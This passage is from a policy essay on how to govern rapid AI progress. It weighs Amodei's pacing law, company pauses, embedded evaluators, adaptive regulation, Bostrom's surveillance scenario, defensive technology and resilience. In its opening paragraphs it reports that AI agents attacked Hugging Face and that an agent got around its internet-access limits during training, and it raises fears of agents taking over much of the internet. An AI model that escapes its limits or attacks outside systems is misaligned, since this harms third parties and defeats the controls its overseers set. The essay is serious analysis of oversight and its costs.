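In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further that September and said that companies should actually slow down. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. Under his three-step plan, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would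 try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks the pause people called for in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models behave in ways worth studying. But the value of a delay depends on whether researchers use the time and whether research can solve the problem.

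By then some companies had stopped parts of their work. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training, and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic announced in August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. A company can evidently stop within days when it wants to, but these pauses followed incidents, and each company decided for itself when to start again.

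On 30 November Amodei proposed a law with five elements, listed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the whole frontier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. A company that built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.

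If a company produces a new generation of models every six months and makes no progress during the wait, a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by between a quarter and a third. The real effect would be smaller, because the staff and their older models would keep working. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. On the same assumptions, that would slow it by at most 7 per cent.

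Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Diario TI, Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and describes the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and plans to move more than 100 others. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but the cost of these measures evidently didn't alarm them.

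Karpf, who studies technology companies' manifestos, distrusts that combination of caution and profit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei now agrees that voluntary measures aren't enough and wants the law to bind every leading company. This partly answers the objection, but a company that helps write the rules can still write them to suit itself.

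Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Elon Musk, by contrast, thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding new abilities would help against criminals who rely on public products, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test. It would also leave the strongest tools with a few companies and whichever governments can command them.

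Rivalry is the most serious obstacle. If one company slows down alone, it loses customers, and if the United States slows down alone, it may lose its lead. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China has little reason to join a slowdown. Chinese models are catching up, and China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a joint slowdown would hold China back just as its advantages began to count. Amodei also pairs pacing with tighter limits on selling chips to China, to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. China is unlikely to agree to a slowdown designed to keep it behind, and its foreign ministry dismissed his essay as fearmongering. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump has also rejected a slowdown, for fear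 of China.

Amodei opposes a full pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still object to a pause that bound everyone, including China. Under such a pause, the first argument would no longer apply, and the case against pausing would rest on the benefits and on Amodei's confidence in safety. Mowshowitz finds no real explanation for that confidence.

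The benefits are a serious consideration. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and people will die during any delay whom better medicine would have saved. If a delay of T years costs b lives a year, and a catastrophe would kill L people, the delay saves lives on balance if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than

bT / L

Suppose a year's delay would lead to five million deaths and the catastrophe would kill 1.2 billion people, Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points. For a six-week delay, the figure is about 0.05 points. These inputs are guesses, but the lost benefits rule out a short delay only if the risk is very small or the time wouldn't be used well enough to reduce it, either of which someone could reasonably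 believe.

### Making government faster and better informed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Adaptive regulation is meant to speed them up. Legislators set a rule's aim and let an agency change the details as the technology changes, or they make a law expire unless they renew it. Amodei's proposed law is partly adaptive. An agency would set capability thresholds, rather than cap computing power, and block models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that he suggests no values for these thresholds.

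American drug law has used this method since 1984, when officials gained the power to ban a newly discovered drug temporarily without waiting for Congress. By the 2010s, chemists were getting around the bans by slightly altering fentanyl, a very strong opioid, to make substances that weren't yet illegal. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned the whole chemical family. New variants became rarer, so the ban narrowed the gap. But deaths from synthetic opioids more than doubled between 2018 and 2022, mostly because of fentanyl itself, which was already illegal for unauthorised use. The ban also covered substances that nobody had tested, and some scientists complained that it obstructed their research.

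The main drawback of adaptive rules is that they give officials a lot of discretion. This makes it harder for companies to plan and gives voters less say over the details. An industry that has captured its regulator can also weaken an adaptable rule much more quickly than it could change a statute. A legislature can limit this risk by making the agency publish its reasons and letting courts review them, but both take time.

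A fast agency also needs to know what is happening inside AI companies. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports the commitment that Amodei announced in September, which OpenAI soon promised to match. Embedded evaluators from organisations such as METR would have the same kind of access as an employee and could report incidents. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. An evaluator with that access might have connected the warning signs that separate teams at OpenAI had seen in May and July.

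The model for this is banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks. Beverly Hirtle and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared similar American banks that received different amounts of supervision. The more closely supervised banks made less risky loans and didn't grow more slowly or earn less. But examiners who work inside a bank can still miss a scandal. At Wells Fargo, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The regulator's own review later found that its examiners knew in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints but failed to find out what was behind them.

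Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz says that neither it nor OpenAI has given them the same access as an employee, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. He also worries that a company that wants to evade risk assessments and audits could satisfy them on paper. If an evaluator can see a problem but can't stop the work, the company still decides whether to continue. Amodei's law would give regulators the power to stop it.

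AI might also help officials work faster. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant for three months, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But when the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial, it found no good evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Software can summarise 10,000 consultation responses in an afternoon, which helps an understaffed regulator, but it can't make 27 governments agree on a law, which usually takes longer than reading the responses. If officials need two months to notice a danger, 24 to agree on a rule and six to enforce it, a tool that halves the time needed to notice the danger saves one month out of 32.

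### Watching people more closely

Bostrom lists four ways to stabilise a world in which technology puts mass destruction within easy reach: restrict technological development, remove dangerous motives, prevent crimes before they happen, and establish effective global governance. He thinks the first two could give only limited protection, because stopping all invention is hardly realistic and would itself be a disaster, and changing every dangerous person's mind is too difficult. He concludes that a general solution would need far stronger policing within states and government between them.

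To illustrate the policing, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the images for signs that the wearer is preparing an attack. If it detects any, it alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. At $140 a person, the system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, which he puts at less than 1 per cent of world output. He adds that it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

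False alarms would be a bigger problem than money. Bostrom predicts that if attackers had already destroyed a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Suppose that 800 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass murder, and that the system correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of both the guilty and the innocent. It would catch 799 plotters and accuse eight million innocent people, or about 10,000 for each plotter. To meet even Bostrom's ratio of a hundred to one, the system could wrongly accuse no more than one innocent person in 100,000. Human officers would clear many of the accused, but they would have to investigate millions of people.

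Surveillance also does little to stop governments from attacking each other. Bostrom notes that strong control over their own populations has helped modern states fight the bloodiest wars in history. He therefore adds global governance, which could forbid every state to use a weapon and send inspectors to check. It could also act against a country that refused to watch its own citizens, since one unwatched laboratory might be enough to start a pandemic. But the nuclear powers have not agreed to disarm despite decades under the threat of annihilation, even though Bostrom estimates that disarmament could have saved them more than ten trillion dollars.

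Bostrom doesn't recommend any of this or judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He recognises that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government in the wrong hands might never fall. His main practical argument is that nobody could build a reliable system of this kind overnight, so a world that waits for the first attack may be too late. That argument applies equally to the protections against abuse, which would take years to build and would have to be in place before the system is.

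The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks surveillance could increase the danger it is meant to reduce. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that totalitarian governments and ideologies produce many of the people who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. In his view, more surveillance makes society more repressive, which leads more people to hate it and gives governments a reason for still more surveillance.

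In 2006 the economist Alberto Abadie found that countries with an intermediate level of political freedom had a higher risk of terrorism than very free or very repressive ones. A free country that gradually restricted its citizens might therefore pass through the range where the risk is highest, although a comparison between countries doesn't show how the risk in any one country would change.

If policing stops nine in ten people plotting attacks alone, repression would have to increase the number of such plotters tenfold to cancel the gain. If policing stops only half, a doubling would be enough. Ćirković's argument is therefore strongest against mediocre surveillance, which is the kind governments are most likely to build.

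Ćirković proposes two alternatives. One is to map possible technologies in advance, as strategy games show players which inventions lead to which, so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones. He grants that critics may think this too complex, but replies that experts have often called things impossible shortly before somebody did them. A more awkward problem is that an accurate map would be extremely useful to anyone looking for a dangerous invention. Bostrom's imaginary Szilard faced the same difficulty when he tried to warn his colleagues that nuclear weapons were easy to make.

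The other option is to resist totalitarianism and deradicalise the people it has damaged. This has few risks, and a freer society is worth having anyway, but deradicalisation has a weak record. Most programmes have never been tested against a proper control group. Usman Khan, who stabbed two people to death near London Bridge in 2019, had been through two British programmes intended to make him less dangerous.

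### Favouring defence

Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. The principle can help even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because it still matters whether a vaccine arrives before the weapon it protects against. Some applications seem fairly clear. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for bombs that are easier to build. He would also encourage better ways to detect disease outbreaks.

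Covid-19 vaccines show how much early defensive work can achieve. Scientists had already learned from research on related viruses how to stabilise the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. When Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, Moderna settled on a vaccine design within two days. Regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December, and Oliver Watson and colleagues estimate that the first year of vaccination prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the 11 months between the sequence's publication and authorisation, so speeding them up could save far more time than designing vaccines faster.

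Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, turned a similar idea into a political programme in 2023. His programme, called defensive acceleration or d/acc, proposes speeding up technologies that make the world easier to defend without giving anyone central control. His examples include clean air, vaccines, secure software and better ways of checking claims online. Unlike policing, these technologies would protect people from rulers as well as from criminals. Encrypted phones, for example, protect dissidents from a dictator, but they also help people plotting crimes hide from the police.

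The usual objection is that nobody can reliably tell the two kinds of technology apart. A program that finds flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers, and some vaccine research produces knowledge about dangerous viruses. Defence may also be harder in some fields, and Bostrom admits that his principle offers no lasting solution there. Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone either. In 2025 he suggested that if the danger from AI became severe, governments might need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. That would require chips that work only with regular international approval, which is a form of the central control his programme was meant to avoid.

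Governments can also limit access to dangerous tools without banning them. Bostrom suggests background checks in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. Australia offers some evidence that such limits work. It had 13 shootings that killed at least five victims each in the 18 years up to 1996, when it banned many rapid-fire guns and bought back hundreds of thousands. It had none in the next 22 years. Such a long gap would be very unlikely if the old rate had continued, though the ban may not be the only cause. In December 2025, however, two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach, and one of them owned his guns legally.

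Access limits depend on the people who apply them. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested DNA suppliers in 2023, 36 of 38 filled orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, though proper screening should have stopped those orders. Limits also do little once the necessary materials are widely available or the instructions are public. They work best in the first years of a dangerous technology, when few people can use it, and Bostrom thinks that even a few years could allow time for a more lasting solution.

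Resilience means accepting that some attacks will succeed and trying to limit the damage. In June 2017 a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine spread around the world and wiped the computers of the shipping company Maersk. The company recovered within about ten days because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected a single server before the attack, leaving one intact copy of data it needed to rebuild its network. Any organisation can deliberately keep a disconnected copy so that its recovery doesn't depend on luck, as Maersk's did.

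Several imperfect protections can work very well together. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others. The epidemic will shrink only if that number falls below one. If cleaner indoor air prevents half of the infections and rapid testing prevents 40 per cent of the rest, each person infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others, and the epidemic dies out, although neither measure would be enough alone.

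These measures also help even if nobody has correctly identified the threat, whether it is a terrorist, a government, a laboratory accident or software that attacks without being told to. But they cost money every year, and voters tend to reward relief after a disaster more than preparation for it. Resilience is also no help after a catastrophe that leaves no survivors.

### Comparing the remedies

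The gap claim has four premises: (1) technology gains power quickly, (2) human dispositions change slowly, (3) good governance depends on those dispositions, and (4) nothing else makes up the shortfall. The timings in the table are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Premise it attacks | How soon it could act | Whom it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral education | 4, by changing norms | Months for a course, a generation for a society | Both, weakly, since more people might refuse to help |
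| Moral bioenhancement | 2 | Decades, if ever | Neither reliably |
| Pacing | 1 | Weeks for one company, years for a treaty | Lone attackers, for a while |
| Adaptive regulation and embedded evaluators | 4 | Months, once a law or agreement exists | Mainly lone attackers |
| Preventive policing | 4 | Years | Lone attackers, but it strengthens malevolent rulers |
| Global governance | 4 | Decades | Both, unless a malevolent ruler controls it |
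| Defensive technology | 4, and 3 where it works automatically | Weeks for software, months or years for vaccines | Both, in some fields |
| Limits on access | 1, by slowing the spread of dangerous tools | Months to years | Lone attackers, until the tools become common |
| Resilience | 4 | Days for backups, years for buildings | Both, if enough people survive |
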